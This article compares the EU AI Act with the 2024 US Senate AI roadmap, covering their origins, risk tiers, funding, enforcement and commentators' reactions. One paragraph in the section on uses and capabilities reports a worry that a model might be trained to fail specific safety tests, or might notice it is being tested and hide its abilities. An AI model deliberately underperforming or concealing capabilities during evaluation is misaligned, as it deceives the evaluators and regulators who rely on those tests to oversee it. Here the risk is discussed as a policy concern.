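# The EU AI Act as a contrast to the 2024 Senate AI roadmap

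## How the EU law and the Senate roadmap came about, 2021 to May 2024

On 15 May 2024 four United States senators published a 31-page report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on what Congress should do about AI. They were the Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The report became known as the roadmap because its subtitle began "A Roadmap". It has no legal force; the senators recommended spending and left any rules for the Senate's committees to write. On 21 May the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states vote, gave final approval to the AI Act. The Act binds companies and public bodies that put AI systems on the European market or use them there, and it carries heavy fines.

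The timing of the EU law and the Senate roadmap invited comparison, as did the difference in kind between them. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators around the world had so far issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024), a legal blog post published two days after the roadmap, said that, in contrast to Europe's approach, it did not "propose or even contemplate a comprehensive AI law". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found few calls for explicit guardrails in the roadmap, "drawing a further distinction between the U.S. and the EU". By then, American politicians had been contrasting their plans with Europe's for about a year.

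### How the AI Act works

The Act takes a risk-based approach, imposing stricter duties on AI systems that could do more harm. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* page sets out four levels of risk. The law bans practices at the highest level, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with narrow exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The 2024 text had eight such bans. The European Commission, the EU's executive, now lists a ninth, which legislators added in 2026 to cover "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

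High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones, and companies may sell them if they meet set requirements. *Scope and objectives*, the European Commission's set of questions and answers on the law, describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or be such a product itself, as some medical software is. Or its provider may intend it for a use on a list that covers eight sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and border control. Because the intended purpose decides the classification, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk but software that ranks restaurants is not. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. Most providers do this themselves, though some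 types of system need an outside body.

For chatbots and systems that generate images or text, the Act mostly requires only transparency, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at a deepfake. It does not regulate the remaining systems, such as spam filters and AI-enabled video games, which the Commission says make up the vast majority of AI systems used in the EU.

A separate chapter of the law covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. Their makers have some documentation and copyright duties, and further duties if a model could pose "systemic" risks. The law presumes such risks if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

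According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% for makers of general-purpose models. The maximum for banned practices rose during the negotiations from €30 million or 6% in the draft that Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2022) summarised.

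### Three years in Brussels

EU leaders asked the Commission in October 2020 for a clear definition of high-risk AI, and the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Under EU procedure, the Council and the elected European Parliament each adopt a position on a proposal and then negotiate a common text. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT; the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023; and negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. The Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council approved it unanimously on 21 May, according to JURIST's *EU officially approves world’s first landmark AI legislation* (2024). The law entered into force on 1 August.

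The EU AI Act took three years and a month to get from proposal to final vote. Even so, the most common American complaint about it was that the Europeans had hurried.

### Schumer's plan for an American model

A week after the Parliament's vote of June 2023, Schumer presented his SAFE Innovation Framework at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability (users being able to learn why a system gave a particular answer). He said innovation should be the "North Star", but he also wanted rules. Without guardrails, he argued, companies would not restrain themselves if their competitors did not have to, and a frightened public might turn against the technology altogether (CSIS, 2023).

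The second half of the plan concerned procedure. Schumer considered ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions per senator, too slow for such a fast-moving technology. He would instead bring experts and critics together in a series of "AI Insight Forums", "doing years of work in a matter of months". He promised to work hard for "comprehensive legislation" on a timeline of months rather than years, but warned that success was not guaranteed.

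Gregory Allen, who directs the think tank's AI centre, then asked about foreign efforts and named the AI Act first. Schumer replied that none of them had "captured the imagination of the world", that governments had already withdrawn or changed some, and that "most of them were quite quick". He said that if the American proposal was good enough, "the rest of the world will follow". A law firm, by contrast, described Schumer as "playing catch up with the EU" in the title of a note on Mondaq, and thought it "likely no coincidence" that his effort began as the European draft advanced.

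### The objections of September 2023

The complaints had become more specific by 6 September, when Roll Call reported in *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* that American lawmakers, congressional aides and experts thought the European draft too hasty and too narrow. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a computer science background who led an informal AI group in the House of Representatives, thought it too restrictive. He said that any system above the low-risk category would in effect need a licence, which he called "a permission slip from the government to use AI".

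That overstated what the draft required. Limited-risk systems had disclosure duties but did not need approval, and a conformity assessment that a company performs on its own product differs considerably from a government licence. Obernolte's follow-up question was better. He asked what happens when a company retrains an algorithm that has already passed. Under the final law, the provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system or its purpose, which leaves room for dispute over what counts as substantial.

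Allen's more fundamental objection was that sorting AI systems by application suits older technology but works poorly for ChatGPT. For most of the previous decade, Allen told Roll Call, AI had been "application specific", so a system trained to recognise cats was no use for anything else. With ChatGPT, "you could have it dispense medical advice or write a screenplay".

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. When generative AI arrived, some in the Parliament wanted to leave it out of the law and others wanted to class it as high-risk. OpenAI and Google lobbied European governments against the high-risk label, arguing that the technology was not dangerous in itself, though people could misuse it. The draft that the Parliament adopted in June 2023 kept generative systems out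 of the risk categories and set separate requirements for them: labeling their output, designing against illegal content and publishing summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

The final Act went further, with a full chapter on general-purpose models and extra duties for the makers of the most powerful ones. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. This partly answers Allen, because the maker of a large model now has obligations whatever its customers do with it. But the high-risk category still depends on intended purpose, so an all-purpose assistant does not become high-risk merely because someone asks it about a rash.

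Jerry McNerney, a former Democratic congressman who had co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus, told Roll Call that the risk-based approach "won't even touch a whole lot of questions", such as whom to sue when something goes wrong. He and Obernolte wanted different laws, though both made the European one look premature.

Dragos Tudorache, the Romanian member of the European Parliament who had helped steer the Act to a vote, said Europe began work on the law early because self-regulation by companies was "no longer sufficient". Starting before the technology was widely known gave legislators time to learn. Tudorache and colleagues arranged briefings on everything from farming to space exploration, and the number of members who understood the subject grew until the Parliament could pass a draft. In Washington, Tudorache said, interest was limited to a "handful of lawmakers, until ChatGPT came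 out". McNerney similarly recalled that attendance at the AI caucus fell after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Tudorache added that Japan, Canada, India, South Korea and others were already talking with the Europeans about their approach. These were among the countries that Schumer hoped would follow an American model.

A week later, on 13 September, Schumer told reporters after the first Insight Forum, "If you go too fast, you can ruin things," and added that the European Union had gone "too fast". Kanishka Singh, who reported the remark for Reuters, noted that more than 160 executives, from companies including Renault and Meta, had signed an open letter warning that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Schumer also told reporters that he meant to have a law passed in "months", according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’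 on AI legislation after forum with Musk*.

Those two statements are hard to reconcile. The European draft was by then nearly two and a half years old and still three months away from a deal. The remark makes more sense as a complaint that Brussels had written its rules before it knew what the technology would become, and the late changes to cover generative AI lend that some support. But the EU did at least have a draft to amend. Schumer also saw a need for regulation. "Government must play a role in requiring these safeguards," he had said that morning, in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*.

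### From one large law to many bills

Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) reports that more than 60 senators attended that first forum and heard from some 20 technology and civil society leaders, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Eight more closed-door forums followed, the last two on 6 December. The forums' subjects included the workforce, elections, copyright, national security and "doomsday scenarios" (Fortune, 2023).

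Miller (2023) pieced together who attended in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. Of the 127 guests at the first seven forums, 13 came from labour unions. The ninth, on national security, leaned furthest towards industry, with two civil liberties groups and one union among 21 guests. Allen also attended. At the eighth, Schumer gave each of 17 participants up to thirty seconds to estimate the probability that artificial general intelligence would end in catastrophe and the probability that it would go well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question, arguing that the outcome depended on what people decided to do.

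Some senators thought the process was a poor substitute for legislation. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, skipped the September meeting and called it a "giant cocktail party" for the big technology companies. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted Congress to propose a bill.

The plan for that bill changed publicly on 24 January 2024. In the discussion that CSIS published as *Global Technology Competition in the Age of AI* (2024), Allen reminded Young that Schumer had spoken of comprehensive legislation and asked whether the result might instead be many bills. Young answered, "That is fair to say." The Washington Times (2024) reported this as a shift from Schumer's original outline and a sign that the Senate might move more slowly than backers had hoped.

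The shift was smaller than headline accounts suggest. Schumer had said from the start that committees must remain "the key drivers" of the Senate's work on AI. Young's model was the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American semiconductor production. Committees had passed separate bills for that law, and senators then combined them on the floor. In February Young still expected the AI bills to end up in one package, as Nextgov reported in *Senate committees to start marking up AI bills soon, senator says* (2024).

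Young's reasons differed from the European view more than the procedure did. Young said that in most cases Congress should adapt existing laws, such as those on civil rights or consumer protection, to the new technology, and that only a minority of problems would be entirely new. The Commission justifies the AI Act on the opposite ground, that existing legislation gives some protection but is "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring".

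By May 2024 Schumer had dropped the idea of waiting for a single law. "We're not going to wait to have one huge comprehensive plan," he said at a technology conference early that month (quoted in Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). The roadmap followed on 15 May, requesting $32 billion and listing many topics for the committees. Schumer told the Senate that each bill would move as soon as it was ready. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he said, and he hoped they would pass some legislation by the end of the year (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*).

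## What the roadmap proposed and what the AI Act required

The senators, writing as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, put funding first. They urged the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee, which drafts the chamber's spending bills, to raise federal spending on "(non-defense) AI innovation" to at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". Most of the remaining pages list subjects on which they encouraged other committees to legislate or consider legislating.

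### Where the $32 billion came from

The $32 billion figure was three years old. It came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise it. *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the action plan for one chapter of the commission's final report that year, started from the roughly $1 billion that the government spent on non-defense AI research and development in fiscal year 2020 and recommended doubling it annually. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* applies that rate from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. The commission described all its figures as initial estimates. It argued for the increase on the grounds that professors and graduate students were leaving universities for industry. It also thought public money should pay for work that companies might neglect, such as methods for testing AI systems and protecting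 privacy.

The commission had meant the money for research and development. The senators kept the amount but proposed spending it on "innovation," a broader term, and their list includes election security grants and better computer systems for federal agencies. They did not take up the commission's proposal for a new agency, a National Technology Foundation, to distribute some of the money.

They also left the yearly steps out of the recommendation. In May 2024 the government was in fiscal 2024, for which the commission had recommended $8 billion. The last three steps appear only in the roadmap's appendix, in a summary of the second Insight Forum, where everyone present supported spending at least those amounts. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a line-by-line review of the roadmap, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that the senators had turned a gradual increase into a demand for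 $32 billion at once. The recommendation was to reach that level "as soon as possible," with no year given, so the text doesn't show whether he was right. Federal spending was still only about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*.

To close the gap, the senators asked the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency appropriations, which Congress can pass outside the normal budget process and its spending limits. They listed twelve priorities, starting with a research effort across the Energy and Commerce departments, the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, which includes making government data usable by AI. Next are the unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act. Mowshowitz thought Congress had already funded these, but a reader corrected him in the comments on his post, explaining that Congress had mostly authorised spending for the science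 half of the law without appropriating it.

Other items are research on advanced chips, prize competitions called "AI Grand Challenges", and the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The senators wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for the new US AI Safety Institute and a backlog of building maintenance. They also wanted more staff and better software for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on chips. A separate list of defense items has no total and includes tools for evaluating models at the nuclear weapons agency and military logistics.

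The roadmap doesn't say how much money each of its twelve priorities should get. Mowshowitz complained that Schumer had taken the commission's number and attached a list of wishes "without bothering to create a budget of any kind". The commission had given a sum for each of its proposals, such as $25 million for AI testbeds at NIST and $200 million a year for new research institutes. The omission makes the roadmap hard to judge as a spending plan. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that semiconductors would absorb most of the $32 billion, and a chip subsidy is a very different policy from safety testing. He still liked many of the items, especially the funding for NIST and the export control bureau.

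The AI Act has no counterpart to this list or to the $32 billion budget request, because it is close to a product safety law and does not fund research. Its chapter on "Measures in support of innovation" covers matters such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. European public money for AI comes through other programmes. The European Commission presents the Act as part of a wider package, alongside an AI Innovation Package, an AI Continent Action Plan and the AI Factories, which give startups and researchers access to supercomputers.

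### Three cases under both texts

The roadmap and the AI Act address many of the same regulatory topics. Their differences are easiest to see in how they treat software that screens job applicants, social scoring, and frontier general-purpose models (those among the most capable of their time).

| Case | AI Act provision | Maximum fine (the higher amount applies) | Original start date | Senate roadmap |
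|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that screens job applicants | Article 6 and Annex III, point 4(a) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026 | Existing law, with "case-by-case requirements" if necessary |
| Social scoring | Article 5(1)(c) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 February 2025; fines from 2 August 2025 | "Consider legislation to ban" it |
| Frontier general-purpose model | Articles 51, 53 and 55 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | A framework for deciding when to require testing before release |

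These dates come from the 2024 text, which KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) summarises by chapter. The EU has since postponed the date for hiring software. For hiring software and social scoring, small companies pay the lower of the two amounts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Hiring software is high-risk because the EU AI Act's Annex III lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's worked examples of high-risk systems include a recruitment agency's tool that searches professional websites and the agency's own files for people who match a recruiter's criteria, then draws up a shortlist. Another example is a tool that produces only scores and rankings, but recruiters rely on them as a primary input, so a biased ranking could shut out women or disabled candidates.

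Articles 9 to 15 require the company that makes such a tool to manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of the training data and write technical documentation. The tool must keep logs, allow for human oversight, meet standards of accuracy and security, and come with instructions for employers. The company then carries out the conformity assessment itself and registers the tool in an EU database. Article 26 requires employers, among other duties, to assign someone competent to oversee the tool. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation if the tool's output led to the decision.

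The roadmap does not specifically address hiring software. Its workforce section covers job losses, retraining and skilled immigration. Hiring software would fall under the senators' general position that existing laws, including civil rights law, "need to consistently and effectively apply to AI systems". They asked committees to look for gaps in those laws and, "if necessary", to place requirements on high-risk uses.

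American employers may not discriminate, with or without AI, so the roadmap's reliance on existing law had some force. The main difference is who has to produce evidence, and when. In Europe the vendor must document the system before selling it, while in the United States an applicant or a regulator would have to notice the discrimination and then prove it. The American approach spares vendors of harmless tools much paperwork, but it works badly when nobody can see why the software rejected someone.

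The senators wrote that an opaque system "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, and they wanted regulators to have access to the information they need for enforcement. Mowshowitz read this as a strict rule that a company cannot use a "black box" that fails to satisfy existing law. He thought such demands threatened AI companies more than bills aimed at catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 1047, because the demands would apply to ordinary products.

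The texts come closest on social scoring, which both treat as something to prohibit. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to what the person did. It would probably cover a landlord who turned tenants away over a score built from their social media posts. It would not cover an ordinary credit score, though Annex III makes that high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that scoring systems outside the ban typically fall into the high-risk category and must meet its requirements.

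The senators encouraged committees to "consider legislation to ban the use of AI for social scoring", and contrasted American freedom with the practice of the Chinese Communist Party. They did not define social scoring, which would have been the hard part, because a broad definition could cover credit bureaus and insurers, while a narrow one aimed at a Chinese-style state system would prohibit something that hardly exists in America. They next asked committees to review whether other uses of AI "should be either extremely limited or banned", which left room for a list like the European one. Mowshowitz, who thinks banning uses causes trouble without solving the real problems, found that sentence chilling.

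The AI Act covers frontier models in its chapter on general-purpose AI, and INNOQ's *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models* summarises the duties. Every maker of such a model must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Makers of models with systemic risk must also test whether the model can be made to misbehave (adversarial testing), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. They do not need a licence or official approval to release a model.

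The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". Compliance would be voluntary, and the industry would write the standards. For compulsory testing, the senators asked committees to develop a framework that specifies "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". Congress would therefore have to agree on when testing might be required before requiring it. Mowshowitz described the relevant passages as "encouraging another group to consider maybe someone doing something".

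The senators' national security proposals have no equivalent in the AI Act, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The senators wanted a framework for deciding "when, or if" to place export controls on powerful AI systems, and a study of security mechanisms built into high-end chips. They also asked when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with information about nuclear weapons. They asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it is and develop a policy to match.

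### Uses and capabilities

Annex III of the AI Act applies rules based on a system's intended use, so a simple scoring program and a huge language model are subject to the same requirements if their makers sell them for ranking job applicants. This approach suits harms that arise from a particular decision about a particular person. It suits general-purpose models less well, as Gregory Allen objected in 2023, and someone who wants help making a weapon will not declare that purpose.

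The senators had heard proposals for several regulatory approaches at the forums, including classification by use and thresholds based on computing power or model size. They encouraged committees to consider one "that focuses on the capabilities of AI systems". Under this approach, testers would find out what a model can do, for instance whether it can help someone break into a computer network or produce a pathogen. The duties would depend on the test results, regardless of how the maker described the product.

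Mowshowitz called this "very good news" and described classifying models by what people say they plan to do with them as "the big easy mistake". His argument is convincing for the most powerful models, but much less so for hiring software. A program that can only sort CVs would pass any test of dangerous capabilities, yet it could still routinely reject qualified women. The senators seem to have accepted this in practice, since they treat social scoring, health care and housing according to how AI is used.

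The AI Act also uses both methods. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to evaluate with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to have these capabilities, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The legal test is therefore capability, and computing power is a proxy for it. A recital in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

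One advantage of measuring computing power is that a company can estimate it before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the count includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the initial training run. But better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. The Act therefore requires the Commission to amend it when necessary.

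For frontier models, the senators' principle was much like the EU's. Where tests cannot measure capabilities directly, they wanted committees to explore "proxy metrics" in the interim, and training compute is the obvious candidate. But the EU had set a compute threshold and attached duties to it, and the senators had done neither.

This was also Mowshowitz's main complaint. He thought the senators asked good questions about the most serious risks, but on the answers, he wrote, "They punt." They did not say whether the developer, an outside evaluator or the government should run the tests, how demanding the tests should be, or what should happen to a model that fails. It also bothered him that the document uses "existential" and "catastrophic" only once each, in the appendix, although many of its proposals make most sense as responses to such risks.

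Mowshowitz's more technical worry was that rules based on a model's capabilities depend on tests that can miss a dangerous ability. The testers might write poor prompts, or the model might need extra software or a little more training before it shows what it can do. A developer might train a model to fail the specific test while leaving the broader ability intact. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Mowshowitz would use evaluations, but he would not trust a reassuring result for very large models that might advance the state of the art. He also objected to the assumption that danger begins only with release, since a model could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it.

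These objections also apply to Europe, because the Act relies on evaluations to find and reduce systemic risks once a model has crossed the threshold. The presumption gives some protection, because a developer whose model does well on a safety test still has to meet the duties. The senators' proxy metrics could have worked the same way if a committee had written them into a bill.

### Where the two overlap

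The roadmap's firmest language on regulation concerns privacy. The senators "support" a strong, comprehensive federal data privacy law, without the usual "consider", and say it should address limits on how much data companies collect, data security, consumers' rights over their data, consent and disclosure, and data brokers. The EU had applied a broadly similar law, the General Data Protection Regulation, since 2018, and the AI Act builds on it.

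The Senate roadmap asked committees to "develop legislation" on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and supported considering similar laws on intimate images shared without consent. The AI Act of 2024 did not ban tools that produce either kind of material, and the EU added its ban only after the roadmap had called for action.

The Act also imposes duties on other shared concerns that the roadmap treated as open questions. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, while the senators asked committees to evaluate whether best practices were needed for keeping "a human in the loop" for some high-impact tasks. The Act requires a public summary of the data used to train general-purpose models, and the senators wanted committees to evaluate whether such transparency was necessary. The senators also suggested legislation that might include best practices for telling people when they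 are dealing with AI.

The roadmap's closest parallel to the Act's high-risk category is its passage on "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses of AI". The senators gave transparency, explainability, and testing and evaluation as examples, and Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain similar requirements for all of them. A committee could have relied on that passage to write much of the European rulebook for hiring, lending or housing, but it would first have had to establish a gap in existing law for each use.

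## How commentators used the comparison in May and June 2024

Few commentators said much about what the two texts had in common. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024) noted that the senators, like the EU, wanted to aim new rules at the riskiest uses of AI. Most commentators who mentioned Europe in the weeks after 15 May stressed the contrast, and they disagreed about which side's approach was better.

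### Europe as a warning

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote in *The Senate's AI Roadmap Sets America on the Right Course* that the roadmap would help the United States avoid "the pitfalls Europe is encountering". She said that EU policymakers had neglected innovation and "plunged into a stringent regulatory regime", and that they now worried they might never catch up with the American economy. Congress, she wrote, seemed to be learning from their "cautionary tale".

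Omaar gave no evidence for the damage in her short press statement. The timing also weakens her argument, because in May 2024 the Act was not yet in force and its first bans were nearly nine months away. Any harm by then must have come from companies anticipating the rules, which is possible because investors plan ahead. But Europe's economic lag is older than the Act, so the Act could at most have made it worse.

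Omaar wrote that some problems might need new rules, but that Congress could handle many others with guidelines or incentives, citing a House bill to support privacy-enhancing technologies. She also wanted a national plan for AI adoption, because research money alone would not get the technology into use. TechTarget's *Schumer's proposed AI policy roadmap blasted by critics* reported her hope that the roadmap would spur legislation, and added that Congress had debated AI bills for months without bringing any to the floor of either chamber.

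The libertarian magazine Reason was more relieved than enthusiastic. Its article *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* was subtitled "It could have been a lot worse" and said the good news was that the senators had not produced an equivalent of Europe's "innovation-killing AI Act". Reason disliked the $32 billion that Omaar welcomed, and pointed out that Goldman Sachs expected private spending on AI to approach $200 billion by 2025.

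Reason also wrote that the roadmap, unlike the AI Act, did not call for "government bureaucrats" to evaluate new AI products for safety before companies could release them to the public. This implies that the Act requires such evaluations, but it requires them for very few products. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that most AI applications face minimal rules or none.

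Officials rarely review even high-risk systems. Under the 2024 text of the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems without an outside body in seven of the eight sensitive areas, including hiring and education. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale.

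The eighth area is biometrics, such as facial recognition. A provider can also assess its own biometric system, but only if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise a "notified body" must assess it, usually a private certification company that a government has authorised. Notified bodies also examine some regulated products, such as medical devices, under the EU's existing product laws. A public authority acts as the notified body only for biometric systems meant for the police, immigration and asylum authorities or EU institutions.

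Reason's description therefore fits a facial recognition system for border guards much better than a new AI product in general. A critic could still object that the paperwork costs money even when no outside body reviews it, and that Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas.

*Reason* said the senators' proposal for frontier models was "more sensibly" designed. But a committee could have used that proposal to require a government laboratory to test models before release, which would have gone further than the AI Act.

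### Europe as proof that Congress was late

Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, drew the opposite lesson. "The EU has moved ahead," she wrote, and American states were starting to fill the void Congress had left. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected her statement and others in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* for the website Tech Policy Press.

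Givens wanted serious bills on privacy and civil rights, with requirements for transparency, explainability and testing. She did not praise any provision of the Act or ask Congress to copy it. She was glad that committees had begun work but found their work "slow and diffuse", and thought the real test was whether the four senators would now help pass the protective parts of their own roadmap.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, cited the AI Act alongside an AI treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and said that such laws "establish necessary safeguards for AI and make genuine innovation possible". In May 2024 nobody could know whether the AI Act would have that effect or the one Omaar feared. Hickok had better evidence for her complaint about procedure. Her group had objected from the start to holding the Insight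 Forums behind closed doors, and she was not surprised that "the powerful had their way".

The fullest argument that regulation might help innovation appeared in Foreign Policy on 10 June. In *How Washington Missed the Boat on AI Regulation*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2024), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wrote that the roadmap placed the United States "in stark contrast to the regulation-friendly European Union", and also to China. Chakravorti argued that people hold back from using AI they do not trust. Radiologists, for example, hesitate to rely on a system when they cannot see how it reached its reading of a scan. In his view, good rules would build trust and so speed up adoption, and without that trust America could lose its lead.

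Chakravorti's historical example was the mobile phone. Europe quickly adopted a common network standard, GSM, while the United States had no nationwide standard and fell behind until Apple released the iPhone. The comparison is weaker than it looks because GSM was meant to make phones and networks work together, not to make products safe, and because, by his own account, the United States recovered through a company's invention.

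Chakravorti also complained that when the senators urged companies to test their systems, they didn't refer to the tests in the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI or other international efforts. He thought they could have set standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The AI Act requires adversarial testing for the most powerful models, but it left most of the method to a code of practice that did not yet exist. The senators could have copied this requirement, but the Act didn't yet offer the detailed standards Chakravorti wanted.

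Schumer had told the New York Times that AI was changing too quickly for regulation and said, "We didn't want to rush this." In *Senate AI group punts on regulation*, in Fortune's AI newsletter, Sage Lazzaro (2024) replied that the EU already had a comprehensive policy and that the senators had been at work for a year, so proposing rules now "would hardly feel like rushing". She also noted that the senators, despite their caution on regulation, wanted money "as soon as possible".

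Lazzaro's second point, about the difference in urgency between spending and regulation, is the stronger one because the senators' own text shows that difference. Europe's example proved that a legislature could pass an AI law, but Schumer had objected since 2023 that Europeans had acted too soon. Answering that objection would take evidence that the Act's rules suited the technology.

The Associated Press brought a similar comparison to general readers. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, reported that "some experts" thought the United States was behind many other countries, including the EU. She did not name them, but quoted Givens next. Jalonick wrongly dated the EU's final approval to March, when only the Parliament had voted; the Council voted six days after her article. She also wrongly wrote that the $32 billion would be spread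 over three years, though the senators had asked for at least that much every year. The IAPP noted the difference between the United States and the EU but did not say which was ahead.

### Half a policy on each side

Ronan Murphy, who directed technology policy work at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thought the EU and the United States each lacked the other's strength. The EU was good at writing rules, and other governments copied them; by his count, 15 American states had followed its privacy law. But those rules had not produced European technology giants, and he did not expect the AI Act to do so either. The United States invested heavily in research but had not passed a major technology law in years, apart from one forcing the sale or ban of TikTok.

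Murphy wanted Europe to invest at American levels, perhaps by drawing on its Covid recovery fund. He also wanted the United States to offer the world an alternative to the AI Act, and regretted that the senators had written "an American plan for an American audience". He pointed out that the senators themselves had warned against leaving a policy vacuum for China and Russia to fill.

The idea that a country needs both investment and rules is sensible, but Murphy's evidence for the split was uneven. He noted that the AI Act contained no spending recommendations and suggested that "maybe it should have", but the EU funds AI through other programmes. America's advantage in money also came mostly from companies. Chakravorti put business spending on AI in 2023 at $67.2 billion, compared with $4.6 billion in federal AI contracts up to that August, nearly all for defense. The $32 billion was money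 the senators still hoped to get.

Murphy also wrote that the AI Act outlaws facial recognition applications, along with any tools that show "racial or other discrimination". Both parts of that claim are too broad, but Scott Nover's article for GZERO Media, *Chuck Schumer’s light-touch plan for AI*, repeated the sentence without correcting it.

The Act bans only some uses of facial recognition. It prohibits companies from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. It also prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* gives the example of mobile cameras that look for wanted people in a shopping mall. According to *Article 5 prohibited AI practices*, exceptions to this ban let police use the technology against the threat of a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain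 crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Unlocking a phone with one's face remains legal, and searching recorded footage for a face is generally classified as high-risk rather than banned.

The Act also does not ban discriminatory tools in general. The Future of Privacy Forum's list of prohibited practices includes biometric categorisation, which means using data about people's bodies to infer traits such as their race, religion or sexual orientation. For example, a social media platform may not guess users' sexual orientation from their photos to choose their advertisements. This prohibition does not cover a hiring program that gives Black applicants lower scores. The Act treats that program as high-risk, while other European laws prohibit the discrimination.

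Murphy, who admired European rule-making, and Reason, which detested it, both made the Act sound stricter than it was.

### A guidance document and a statute

Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy who had briefed the senators, doubted that anyone should have expected them to produce law. "It's not regulation, it's not legislation, it's a guidance document," she said, speaking for herself, in Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*. She thought specific legislation was unlikely in an election year when voters cared most about inflation, but that the senators could have said more about AI in criminal justice and about apps that track women's health. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports a similar defence from Schumer, who told critics he had meant the roadmap to inform the committees, which would then write the bills.

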